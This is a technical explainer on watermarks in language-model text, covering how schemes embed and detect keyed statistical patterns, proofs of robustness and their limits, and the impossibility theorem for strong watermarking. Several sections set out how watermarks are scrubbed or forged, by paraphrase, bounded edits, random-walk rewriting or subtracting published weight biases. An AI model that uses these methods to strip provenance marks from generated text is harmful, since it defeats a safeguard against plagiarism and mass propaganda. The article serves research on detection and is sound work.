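# Text watermarks for language models: the limits of provable robustness and the faults of empirical tests

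## How a text watermark is written and detected

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words. Readers cannot see it, and it adds no hidden characters. A detector is a program that uses a secret key to score a text for the pattern and compares the score with a threshold. For large language models, the idea dates from 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a scheme he had designed at OpenAI. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said he hoped it would hinder abuses such as academic plagiarism and mass-produced propaganda. Several providers, including Google and Anthropic, have since deployed or announced watermarks of this kind.

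The watermark enters at a single step of text generation. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so that token k, with logit l_k, has probability p_k = e^(l_k) / Σ e^(l_i). The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which nearly all the probability is on "Berlin". Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", after which "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and an ordinary system uses a random number to select which one appears.

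A watermark makes that draw depend on the key, and usually on the last few words as well. It doesn't require retraining the model. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. When the next token is almost certain to be "Berlin", entropy is close to zero and a watermark can hardly affect the draw.

### Green and red lists

The scheme that is easiest to follow comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each token, their software feeds the preceding token (and, in the private version, a key) into a function whose output looks random. The result sorts the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, so that a green token k has the probability

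p̂_k = e^(l_k + δ) / (Σ_red e^(l_i) + Σ_green e^(l_i + δ)).

For a red token, the numerator is e^(l_k) and the denominator is the same as for a green token. Setting δ = 2 multiplies a green token's weight by e², about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 88%. A red token with a probability of 99% beforehand still has 93% even if every other token is green. Banning red tokens outright would be simpler to analyse, but with lists of equal size it would have a 50% chance of preventing the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

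Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt. The detector rebuilds the lists from the text and the key, counts the green tokens and runs a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that whoever wrote the text knew nothing of the lists. In that case each token is green with probability γ, and the count G over T tokens has mean γT and variance Tγ(1 − γ). The test statistic measures the surplus in standard deviations:

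z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.12. If the detector finds 80, the z-score is (80 − 50)/6.12, or about 4.9.

The p-value is the probability that an unwatermarked text would score at least this high by chance. The normal approximation gives about 0.5 in a million, but it is inaccurate this far into the tail. An exact binomial calculation gives about 2 in a million, roughly four times as much. This exact test is available because *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) colours each token independently, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues fixed the exact size of the green list.

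Whoever runs the detector must also choose a threshold, which sets the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4, for a nominal rate of 3 in 100,000. In the example, that means flagging a text with 75 or more green tokens. At the nominal rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 30 of a million human-written texts, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 1%.

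The probability that a human wrote a text depends partly on how common watermarked text is among the texts being tested. A p-value does not account for this, although it is easily misread as that probability. Anthropic describes its detector as estimating how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a passage, which is a different quantity from a p-value.

The arithmetic also assumes that each token is independent evidence, which isn't true when phrases repeat. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by counting each repeated word sequence only once.

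On 200-token continuations by OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the test at z > 4 caught 99.4% of watermarked texts with δ = 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary green. With δ = 1, it caught 72.9%. A stronger signal therefore requires a stronger tilt in the model's probabilities, which could make the writing worse.

### Sampling that leaves the probabilities alone

Aaronson's rule avoids the tilt. As he explained on the podcast AXRP (2023), a keyed function computes, for each candidate token i, a number r_i between 0 and 1 from that token and the ones just before it. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

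r_i^(1/p_i).

Raising a number below 1 to a high power pushes it towards zero, so an improbable token gets the highest score only when its r_i is very close to 1. Suppose "grey" has probability 0.6 and r = 0.5, and "overcast" has probability 0.4 and r = 0.7. Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31, "overcast" scores 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, and the model writes "overcast".

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Meta watermark built on this rule, gives a short proof that the rule preserves the model's probabilities. Maximising r_i^(1/p_i) is the same as minimising −ln(r_i)/p_i. If r_i is uniform between 0 and 1, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an alarm clock that rings at random at rate p_i. Among independent clocks, the chance that clock i rings first is its share of the total rate, which is p_i because the probabilities sum to 1. To someone without the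 key, the choice looks like an ordinary random draw. Researchers call such a scheme distortion-free because, averaged over all keys, it leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged.

The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens of the text. It computes the r values from the text and the key, so it doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. In unwatermarked text each term averages 1, and the sum over T tokens follows a Gamma(T, 1) distribution, which gives exact p-values. In watermarked text, the term for a token that the model chose with probability p averages the harmonic number of 1/p. This average is 2.08 when p is 1/4, 1.5 when p is 1/2, and 1 when p is 1, the same as without a watermark. For 200 tokens each chosen with probability 1/2, the sum would be about 300, seven standard deviations above the 200 expected without a watermark.

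"Distortion-free" is a somewhat weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it holds on average over all keys, and a provider may use only one. With a single key, the plain Gumbel-max rule (the usual name for Aaronson's method) always returns the same answer to the same prompt. A repeated phrase also forces the same next word, which can trap the text in a loop. Sander and colleagues restore variety by switching at random between two keys. Another fix is to turn the watermark off whenever the same few preceding tokens recur within a response. This gives a stronger guarantee: the probability of the whole response, not only of each token, matches the original model on average.

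### A small tournament

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme on which Anthropic based its own, reaches the same goal by another route. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, choose each token by a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Suppose there are three rounds, three plausible words, and these scores:

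| Token | Model's probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The software draws 2³ = 8 candidates from the model's own distribution, so likely words enter several times. In this example, it draws "grey" four times and "overcast" and "windy" twice each, then pairs the candidates at random. In round 1, "grey" meets "grey" and one copy advances. "Overcast" beats "grey", "windy" beats "grey", and "overcast" and "windy" tie, so a coin flip decides and "windy" advances. In round 2, "grey" and "overcast" each beat a "windy". "Overcast" then beats "grey" 1 to 0 in the final and becomes the next token.

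*Watermark Smoothing Attacks against Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for the effect of one round. A word of probability P moves to P(2 − G) if it scores 1 and to P(1 − G) if it scores 0, where G is the total probability of the words that score 1. Under this key, three rounds raise "overcast" from 30% to 45%, then 58.5%, then 83%. Under other keys, its probability falls. If the scores are fair coin flips, a round multiplies P on average by 3/2 − P/2 when the word scores 1 and by 1/2 + P/2 when it scores 0, and the mean of those two factors is 1.

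Dathathri and colleagues prove that tournaments with two candidates per match are distortion-free. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem for any number of rounds. Tournaments with three or more candidates per match leave a stronger signal but are not distortion-free.

The detector averages the 0s and 1s over all tokens and rounds. The average is near one half for unwatermarked text and higher for watermarked text. More rounds add evidence, but each uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds contribute less. Dathathri and colleagues mostly use 30 rounds. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) describes a trained classifier that Google also offers for interpreting these scores. Sander and colleagues used a z-test instead in their comparison because the classifier provides no controlled false positive rate.

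A large trial supports the theory on quality. Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from its Gemini chatbot. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. These ratings are a coarse measure of quality, but with so many responses, ordinary users probably don't notice a difference.

### Where there is little signal

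All of these schemes have a weaker signal in low-entropy text. Aaronson's theorem, as he stated it on AXRP, is that the number of tokens a detector needs grows as (1/entropy²) × log(1/error), where entropy is averaged per token. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the text required. Reducing the error requires less additional text, since cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length.

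A watermark is harder to detect in short passages and in factual ones. Anthropic points out that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits. A list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves almost no choice except in the formatting. Detection is also weak in proofread text, since only the few words the model changed can carry the pattern. The audit paper *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) warns that nearly certain word choices can mislead outsiders who probe a model for a watermark. The watermark can't shift such a choice, but tiny fluctuations in the choice's probability can look large when the estimated noise is even smaller.

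The misses in the OPT-1.3B experiment fit this account. In one, the model continued a sports report by reproducing the human original almost word for word, and the watermarked text scored z = −1.13. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, the test at δ = 2 with half the vocabulary green detected all the remaining texts.

Anthropic expects code to carry less of the watermark than most prose, because so much of it has to be exact. But Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, tells a reader that most code should have plenty of entropy, since variable names, spacing and the order of terms in a sum can be chosen freely. He is right that many programs would do the job, but the watermark depends on how the model spreads its probability among them. If a model nearly always names its loop counter "i", that name gives a detector no usable signal.

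For the same reason, detection rates measured on old models are a poor guide to new ones. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. When Sander and colleagues tested their Meta watermark on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, with answers averaging about 150 tokens in five languages, they detected 63.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The OPT-1.3B experiment used a different scheme, length and threshold, so the drop from its 99.4% has several causes.

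### Why the preceding words matter

If the green list were the same at every position, the model would overuse a fixed set of words, and anyone with enough of its output could find them by counting. Making the list depend on the h preceding tokens hides the pattern. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about V^(1+h) tokens to tabulate every list, where V is the vocabulary size. For V = 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and about 3 × 10²³ at h = 4.

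But a longer window makes the watermark more fragile. With h = 4, changing one token spoils its own score and those of the next four. If someone replaces a random tenth of the tokens, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the positions keep both their token and their window. In the worked example, the expected surplus falls from 30 green tokens to about 18, and z falls from 4.9 to 2.9, well under the threshold. With h = 1, 81% of positions keep both, and z falls only to about 4.0. Designers choose windows of intermediate length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest two or three preceding tokens for their basic rule, Sander and colleagues use three, and Dathathri and colleagues use four.

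### Removal, forgery and guessing from style

An attacker may try to remove a watermark or forge one. Removal, also called scrubbing or evasion, means changing a watermarked text so that the detector fails to flag it. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP that he had no defence against a student who asks for an essay in French and puts it through a translation program, or who has a second model paraphrase it. Forgery, also called spoofing, means making the detector flag text that the provider's model did not write. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, imagined a rival company that builds an abusive chatbot and watermarks its output so that OpenAI gets the blame.

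Both are reasons to keep the key secret. With a public key, anyone could check a text, but an attacker could also edit a text until the detector no longer flagged it, or write new text that passes as the provider's. Protecting a watermark against removal also makes forgery somewhat harder to prevent, because a watermark that survives small edits survives the insertion of a "not" that reverses what the model wrote.

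Products such as Pangram and GPTZero instead use classifiers that guess from style whether an AI wrote a text. They need neither a key nor the provider's cooperation, so they can flag the output of models that carry no watermark. But nobody can derive their false positive rate from a null distribution. One has to measure it on samples of human writing, and the measured rate may not hold for texts unlike those samples.

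Classifiers that detect AI text by its style have done well in recent measurements. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three classifiers on 495 human passages. Two flagged none and the third, Originality.ai, flagged 4%. They missed at most 1% of AI text written from a plain prompt. When the AI imitated a particular author, they missed between 10% and 18%, and about a quarter or more for scientific prose. In 2023, Aaronson expected any given classifier to get worse as models came to write more like people. Makers keep updating their classifiers, and the stylistic differences between AI and human text have not disappeared so far. A watermark does not rely on these differences, so text that imitates an author can carry one as well as any other text.

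### What a proof would have to cover

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a simple example of what it means to prove a watermark robust against a particular attacker. A text of 1,000 tokens is written under the hard rule, so every token is green. The green and red lists are equal in size and depend on one preceding token. An attacker who knows the lists may replace any 200 tokens. Each replacement can turn at most two tokens red, the new one and its successor, so at least 600 green tokens remain. This gives a z of at least about 6.3, and the detector still flags the text.

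This argument holds without any experiment for every attacker who makes at most 200 replacements, but not for one who rewords every sentence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues exclude paraphrasing by hand from their threat model, and they assume that any other model the attacker can use is much weaker than the watermarked one. Anyone who claims robustness has to specify which changes the attacker may make, how good the altered text must remain, what the attacker knows about the method, and what the attacker can learn from the detector. The hard case is an attacker who may change every word as long as the meaning stays the same.

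## What the proofs of robustness cover

Several watermarks come with a proof that they survive editing, but each proof holds only if the attacker changes a limited amount of the text and the text has enough entropy. Most of the proofs also rely on an unproven cryptographic assumption.

### One green list for every position

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest proof, for a scheme called Unigram. Unigram is the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues without the window. The key splits the vocabulary once, and the same green list applies at every position of every text. Replacing a token therefore affects only that token's colour.

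Suppose a text has 400 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. Without a watermark, it would have about 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. If the watermarked text has 300, then z = 10. Replacing a green token with a red one lowers the count by one and z by 0.1. If the detector flags anything above z = 4, an attacker needs at least 60 substitutions, or 15% of the tokens, to avoid detection. Insertions and deletions lower z by less per edit. An attacker would need to insert 110 red tokens or delete 135 green ones if using only one kind of edit, and no mixture of fewer than 60 edits is enough.

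This holds even if the attacker knows the green list and has unlimited computing power. If the attacker doesn't know the list and replaces tokens at random, each replacement lowers the number of green tokens by only 0.25 on average, because a quarter of the original tokens are already red and half of the replacements are green. The attacker therefore has to replace about 240 tokens, or 60% of the text.

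In the same example, the inequality that Zhao and colleagues print gives 96 edits, which is more than the true 60. The figure is too high because their derivation leaves out the factor 1/√(γ(1 − γ)) that appears in their definition of z. With the factor restored, the inequality guarantees 48 edits. That is valid but lower than 60, because it combines the worst effect on the green count with the worst effect on the length, and no single edit has both.

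The argument also assumes that the text already scores 10. To prove that watermarked text scores high, Zhao and colleagues assume that entropy is high on average and that favouring green tokens now does not make them rarer later, a condition they call homophily. Their guarantee against false positives is weaker in practice. With a fixed list, a repeated word always has the same colour, so the bound depends on how varied the text is. Even for 400 tokens with no repetition, guaranteeing a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 40, but a text of that length cannot score above 20. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues set thresholds from the measured scores of unwatermarked text.

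A fixed list is also easier to learn. Zhao and colleagues compared word frequencies in 0.7 million tokens of watermarked text with those in human writing to roughly estimate the list. They then tested an attack that used the true list to swap green words for red synonyms from WordNet. The probability that a watermarked text outscored an unwatermarked one fell from 1.00 to 0.84, but the text became much less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is to a language model, rose from 45 to 193. They conclude that evasion is difficult, but the swaps ignored context, and a current language model given a list of words to avoid would probably damage the prose much less.

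### The cost of a window

Most other schemes, including SynthID-Text, make the pattern at each position depend on the h preceding tokens. If an editor replaces each token independently with probability p, a token and the h tokens before it all stay unchanged with probability (1 − p)^(h+1), and the detection score z falls to about that fraction of its original value.

For the text that starts at z = 10, with the threshold at 4, the window has this effect:

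| Preceding tokens (h) | Substitutions needed in the worst case | Share replaced at random that brings z to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60% |
| 1 | 30 | 37% |
| 2 | 20 | 26% |
| 3 | 15 | 20% |
| 4 | 12 | 17% |

In the worst case, each substitution turns h + 1 green tokens red, so the guarantee falls from 60 substitutions to 60/(h + 1). This is why Zhao and colleagues call Unigram twice as robust as the basic scheme with h = 1. Clustered substitutions turn fewer tokens red than the formula suggests, because their windows overlap.

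### Undetectable watermarks

Cryptographers started from the goal of preserving text quality. In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed that a watermark should be undetectable without the key, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the watermarked model from the original, however many responses it requests. For practical purposes, this is a much stronger condition than distortion-freeness. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, point out that a watermark can be distortion-free even if the model returns the same string every time.

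*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, avoids such repetition by delaying the watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) summarises the method: the model writes without a watermark until the text has built up enough entropy, and that stretch of text then seeds the pattern for what follows. A stretch that random will practically never recur, so the keyed function will practically never receive the same input twice. The scheme assumes only that pseudorandom functions exist, meaning keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. This is among the mildest assumptions in cryptography.

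The detector has to find the seeding passage unchanged. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, explain the trade-off for all schemes of this family. If the pattern depends on a window of ℓ bits, windows start to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples, while the watermark tolerates an error rate well below 1/ℓ. With ℓ = 128, an observer would need about 2⁶⁴ samples to see a repeat, but the watermark survives only if far fewer than one bit in 128 changes. Reducing ℓ to 10 lets the watermark survive more editing, but windows then start to repeat after about 32 samples. The scheme also generated text slowly and, in 2024, lacked experimental validation.

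### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn avoid the trade-off with pseudorandom codes. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. A pseudorandom code is an error-correcting code whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key.

The software watermarks a response by treating the text as a string of bits and choosing them with a fresh codeword instead of random numbers. When the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the software can output the codeword's bit. When the model gives 1 a probability of 90%, a codeword bit of 1 can raise this to 100% and a bit of 0 can lower it to 80%, which still averages 90%. The text becomes a noisy copy of the codeword, with more noise where entropy is low, and edits add further noise.

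The detector's key is a set of secret parity checks. Each check covers t positions and holds if the bits there add up to an even number. About half the checks hold in a random string, while all of them hold in a codeword. If noise flips each bit of the codeword with probability q, the share that holds falls to 1/2 + (1 − 2q)^t/2. With 10% of bits flipped, this is 76% for checks of three bits and 55% for checks of ten. The detector counts the checks that hold and looks for a surplus over one half.

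Short checks give a strong signal, but an attacker can find them by trying every combination of t positions. Christ and Gunn let t grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length n, so this search takes roughly n^(log n) steps. Their security proof relies on learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of telling corrupted codewords of a random linear code from random bits. Its hardness is a standard assumption in cryptography. They prove that the codewords look random if LPN is hard even for algorithms that run for 2^(O(√n)) steps. The same result holds if LPN is hard for polynomial-time algorithms and these algorithms also can't recognise a hidden sparse parity check (the planted XOR assumption).

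Given enough high-entropy text, the watermark survives cropping and the random flipping of any constant share of bits below one half. It also survives random deletion at any constant rate below 1, but only in "variable" text (roughly, text with few repeated words). Golowich and Moitra object that this condition conflicts with decades of linguistics, since earlier words strongly influence later ones. They add that, with a small change to the proof, the result on bit flips extends to changes an attacker picks deliberately, but the result on deletions does not.

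A reviewer pointed out that the planted XOR assumption was false for the parameters in the first version of Christ and Gunn's paper, and the original argument for robustness overlooked a dependence between successive codewords in a long response. Christ and Gunn fixed both problems and kept their main results.

### Insertions and deletions

Inserting a single bit shifts every bit after it, so any parity check that extends past that point uses the wrong bits. Golowich and Moitra handle this with a large alphabet in which each symbol is the number of a position in a codeword. An insertion elsewhere doesn't change which position a symbol refers to. Their watermark is undetectable and survives a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, wherever the attacker makes them. They assume that local weak pseudorandom functions exist, which are keyed functions whose output looks random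 even though it depends on only a few bits of a random input.

The large alphabet makes the entropy condition demanding. The vocabulary must grow with the desired level of security, and the average token must have at least a constant fraction of the maximum possible entropy. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that maximum is 15.6 bits. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) estimates that realistic text has about one bit of entropy per word and calls the requirement unrealistic. Golowich and Moitra suggest merging neighbouring tokens into larger units as a heuristic.

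The 2025 paper removes this obstacle with a code over two symbols. For any constant entropy α per token, it gives an undetectable watermark that survives a share of edits on the order of α⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the entropy therefore divides the tolerated share by about 128. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the detection key and unlimited computing power. A provider could therefore publish the detector without weakening this guarantee, but would need separate protection against forgery.

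All earlier pseudorandom codes are vulnerable to the n^(log n) search for a hidden sparse pattern. Christ and colleagues avoid sparse patterns but rely on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. They take codewords of a Reed–Solomon code, a classical error-correcting code, shuffle the positions in a secret order, relabel the symbols at each position with a secret table, and corrupt a constant fraction of the symbols at random. The conjecture is that the result looks random. This follows from an older conjecture about "permuted puzzles". They also show that the new conjecture would be false in general if any one of the three steps were left out. Cryptographers have had little time to attack it.

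Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, return to the better-studied assumptions of Christ and Gunn. Their code lets anyone write codewords with a public key, which the 2025 construction does not allow. They use a random mapping that turns k edits into on the order of k² substitutions, then apply an ordinary pseudorandom code. The squaring means they can guarantee survival only for n^(1−c) edits in n bits, where c is a positive constant, so the tolerated share of edits shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. With c = 1/2, it would be 1% for 10,000 bits (100 edits) but 0.1% for a million bits (1,000 edits).

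| Construction | Changes covered | Entropy condition | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable watermark (2023) | Any, if one high-entropy passage stays intact | Enough within that passage | Pseudorandom functions |
| Pseudorandom code (2024) | Constant share of substitutions; random deletions | High; few repeated words for deletions | LPN, or LPN with planted XOR |
| Indexing code (2024) | Constant share of any edits | Constant fraction of the maximum, with a large vocabulary | Local weak pseudorandom functions |
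| Permuted code (2025) | Share of any edits on the order of α⁷ | Any constant α per token | Permuted codes conjecture |
| Public-key edit code (2026) | n^(1−c) edits of any kind | No large alphabet needed | LPN, or LPN with planted XOR |

These results describe what happens as texts and keys grow. The constants needed to apply them to a 500-word text are missing or unfavourable, so none of the results gives the number of words a student would have to change in an essay to remove the watermark.

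### Many prompts, many blocks

The original proofs concern a single response to a single prompt, but people usually adjust their prompts and ask again. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) shows with a counterexample that robustness for a single response does not guarantee robustness over repeated use. The counterexample modifies any robust scheme so that the software runs the detector on each prompt and, if the prompt carries the watermark, gives an unwatermarked response. For any fixed prompt, the response almost always still carries a robust watermark, so the modified scheme meets the original definition. But a user can paste a response back in as the next prompt and receive unwatermarked text.

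The definition by Cohen and colleagues allows the attacker to send many prompts, each depending on earlier answers, and to assemble a text from all the responses. It divides each response into blocks just long enough to contain a required amount of entropy. The detector must flag any text that contains close enough copies of k blocks. What counts as close enough depends on the scheme. For the undetectable watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, one exact copy of a block is enough. Cohen and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds under adaptive prompting, with no new hardness assumption. They conjecture that the guarantees for the codes of Christ and Gunn and of Golowich and Moitra also hold under adaptive prompting. An earlier version of their paper claimed a general proof that covered more schemes, but Christ and Gunn found a flaw in it.

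Blocks also make it possible to trace a text to a user. The software assigns each block at random to one bit of the user's number and writes the block with a key for that bit. To recover the whole number, the detector needs at least one surviving block for each bit. For a number of L bits, L(ln L + λ) surviving blocks keep the chance of missing a bit below e^(−λ). A 20-bit number, enough for a million users, requires 260 surviving blocks for a failure rate of about 1 in 22,000. Detecting the watermark takes only one, so tracing requires much longer excerpts than detection, and longer still if several users combine their outputs to hide who wrote what.

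### Watermarks in published weights

All of these watermarks depend on the software that draws the tokens, so anyone who downloads an open model can run different sampling code and get unwatermarked text. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, put the watermark into the weights instead. The last layer of a language model can add a constant, called a bias, to each token's logit. Their method changes each bias by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε, and these numbers form the key. Tokens with positive numbers then appear slightly more often in the model's output. The text detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in a text.

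The theorem concerns an attacker who has the altered biases and wants a good model without the watermark. The biases can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each token, and the theorem treats distance from the original, unwatermarked point as loss of quality. To remove the watermark, the attacker has to move back towards the original point without knowing in which direction it lies. The proof assumes that the attacker, having seen the altered biases, believes each original bias is normally distributed around the altered one with standard deviation ε. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a step taken without knowing the direction makes almost no progress towards the original point. Adding the watermark moves the point by about ε√n, where n is the vocabulary size, but removing it requires a move on the order of εn/√(log n). For 50,000 tokens, ignoring constants,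 the second move is more than fifty times as long as the first.

The guarantee fails if the attacker knows the original biases. Someone with an unwatermarked copy of the same model can subtract its biases from the watermarked ones to find what the watermark added. If the model's last layer normally has no biases, the original values were all zero, so deleting the biases removes the watermark completely.

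Detection from text alone requires more assumptions. The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the biases of the last layer. Christ and colleagues leave other changes, which would include ordinary fine-tuning, to future work. The text must also contain enough distinct, high-entropy tokens. Their upper bound on the share of missed texts is e^(−ε⁴T) for T distinct tokens, which is about 44% when ε = 0.3 and T = 100. The responses in their experiments were about 300 tokens long, and most had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

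They ran those experiments on two OPT models from Meta. On the 1.3-billion-parameter version, the detector caught at least 80% of responses with 20 or more distinct tokens when ε was at least 0.5. On the 6.7-billion-parameter version, they simulated an attack by adding fresh random noise to the biases. When the noise was as large as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. With twice as much noise and ε = 1, the detector still caught at least half of the responses, and the quality score assigned by another language model had fallen to zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for unwatermarked text. These results agree with the theorem, but the theorem already covers blind noise. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on good text, unlike one who adds blind noise, has information about what good text looks like.

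### Edits do not measure meaning

All the guarantees for text altered after generation set a limit on changes to tokens, bits or blocks. A paraphrase can exceed any such limit without losing anything important. "The committee postponed the vote because several members were ill" might become "With some of its members sick, the committee put off voting." This rewording takes eleven word edits, as many as replacing all ten original words and adding one. In the Unigram example, the guarantee ended at 15% of the tokens.

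Zhao and colleagues list paraphrasing in their abstract among the changes that Unigram provably survives. But in a remark on their definition, they concede that an unwatermarked model can make many edits to a text and keep its meaning. Their evidence that the watermark survives paraphrasing is experimental. After ChatGPT had rewritten texts by LLaMA-7B, the detector caught 86.6% of Wikipedia-style passages and 44.2% of long answers to questions from Reddit, at a false positive rate of 1%. For the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the figures were 56.5% and 32.7%. A fixed list probably helps because "committee" and "members" keep their colours wherever they end up in the new sentence. How many of these words remain depends on the paraphraser, and no theorem bounds the number.

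Golowich and Moitra say they have "honest" or "lazy" editors in mind, such as someone who polishes an AI-written news article or a student with an essay due in an hour. The 2025 paper on permuted codes also covers only bounded edits, because a general impossibility theorem rules out robustness against every attacker.

*RMCW* (2026), a watermark based on Reed–Muller codes, shows that resistance to simple edits does not guarantee resistance to rewriting. On text from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a false positive rate of 1%, its detector caught 90.0% of texts after random deletions, 98.1% after the deletion of continuous stretches and 98.9% after truncation. After thorough rewriting, it caught 8.3%. A rival based on pseudorandom codes caught 45.9% after continuous deletions and 39.7% after truncation. Christ and Gunn's theorem covers cropping only if enough high-entropy text remains.

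Some definitions even rule out a detector that recognises paraphrases. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) requires the detector to accept any text with a long enough passage close to something the model wrote. It also requires that nobody can feasibly produce a text that lacks such a passage but that the detector still accepts. If "close" means differing by only a few edits, a faithful paraphrase that changed many words would count as a forgery if the detector accepted it.

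## The proof that strong watermarking is impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved the theorem that rules out robustness against every attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output clearly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to at most a tenth of the words. All the guarantees for edited text described so far are for weak watermarks.

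Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker can make small changes to a text that have a fair chance of preserving its quality, and can tell whether they did. Most of the disagreement is about whether real attackers have these abilities.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker can use a function Q(x, y) to grade the quality of any response y to the prompt x from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues call this ability a quality oracle ("oracle" is the usual computer science term for a black box that answers one kind of question). The grade measures how well a text answers the prompt, so a good text doesn't have to resemble the one the model wrote. Barak (2023), in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, describes a student who only wants an A and doesn't care about the particular essay ChatGPT wrote.

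The attacker also needs a perturbation oracle, a tool that randomly alters a text, for instance by replacing a few words. The new version must be at least as good as the old one with some fixed minimum probability, ε_pert. This probability can be low, because the attacker can discard worse versions and try again. A long enough series of these changes must also be able to turn any good text into any other good text.

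The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector, or another model as good as the watermarked one, and doesn't have to know which scheme the provider uses.

### A walk among eight sentences

Suppose the prompt asks for one sentence about the weather, and the good answers are "The morning was cold and grey" and the variants that replace "morning" with "day", "cold" with "chilly", or "grey" with "overcast". That makes eight equally good sentences. The secret key selects one of them. The watermarked model always writes that sentence, and the detector flags only that sentence. One key in eight selects any given sentence, so the false positive rate is 12.5%.

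The attacker starts from the watermarked sentence and, at each step, picks one of the three word choices at random and flips a coin to decide it again. If the editing tool proposes "cold and gravy", the attacker rejects that version and tries again. Once every choice has had at least one coin flip, all eight sentences are equally likely, whichever one the attacker started from. The probability that at least one choice has not had a flip is about 5% after 10 steps and below 0.1% after 20.

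The attacker then has a random one of the eight sentences. The chance that it is the one the key selected is 1/8, so the detector misses it with probability 7/8, even though the attacker never learned which sentence was selected. The provider could have the key select four sentences instead of one. The detector would then catch the attacker half the time, but it would also flag half of all innocent answers.

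### The general argument

For real texts, Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a random walk on a graph. The graph's points are all the responses to a prompt that are at least as good as the watermarked one, and an arrow runs from one response to another if the perturbation oracle can turn the first into the second. The attacker uses the quality oracle to reject any step that would leave the graph.

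The proof requires the graph to be irreducible, meaning that a path leads from every point to every other. The graph must also be aperiodic, meaning that the numbers of steps in which the walk can return to its starting point have no common divisor greater than 1. In the weather example, an attacker who swapped a word at every step instead of flipping a coin would break the second condition, because only four of the eight sentences could occur after an even number of steps.

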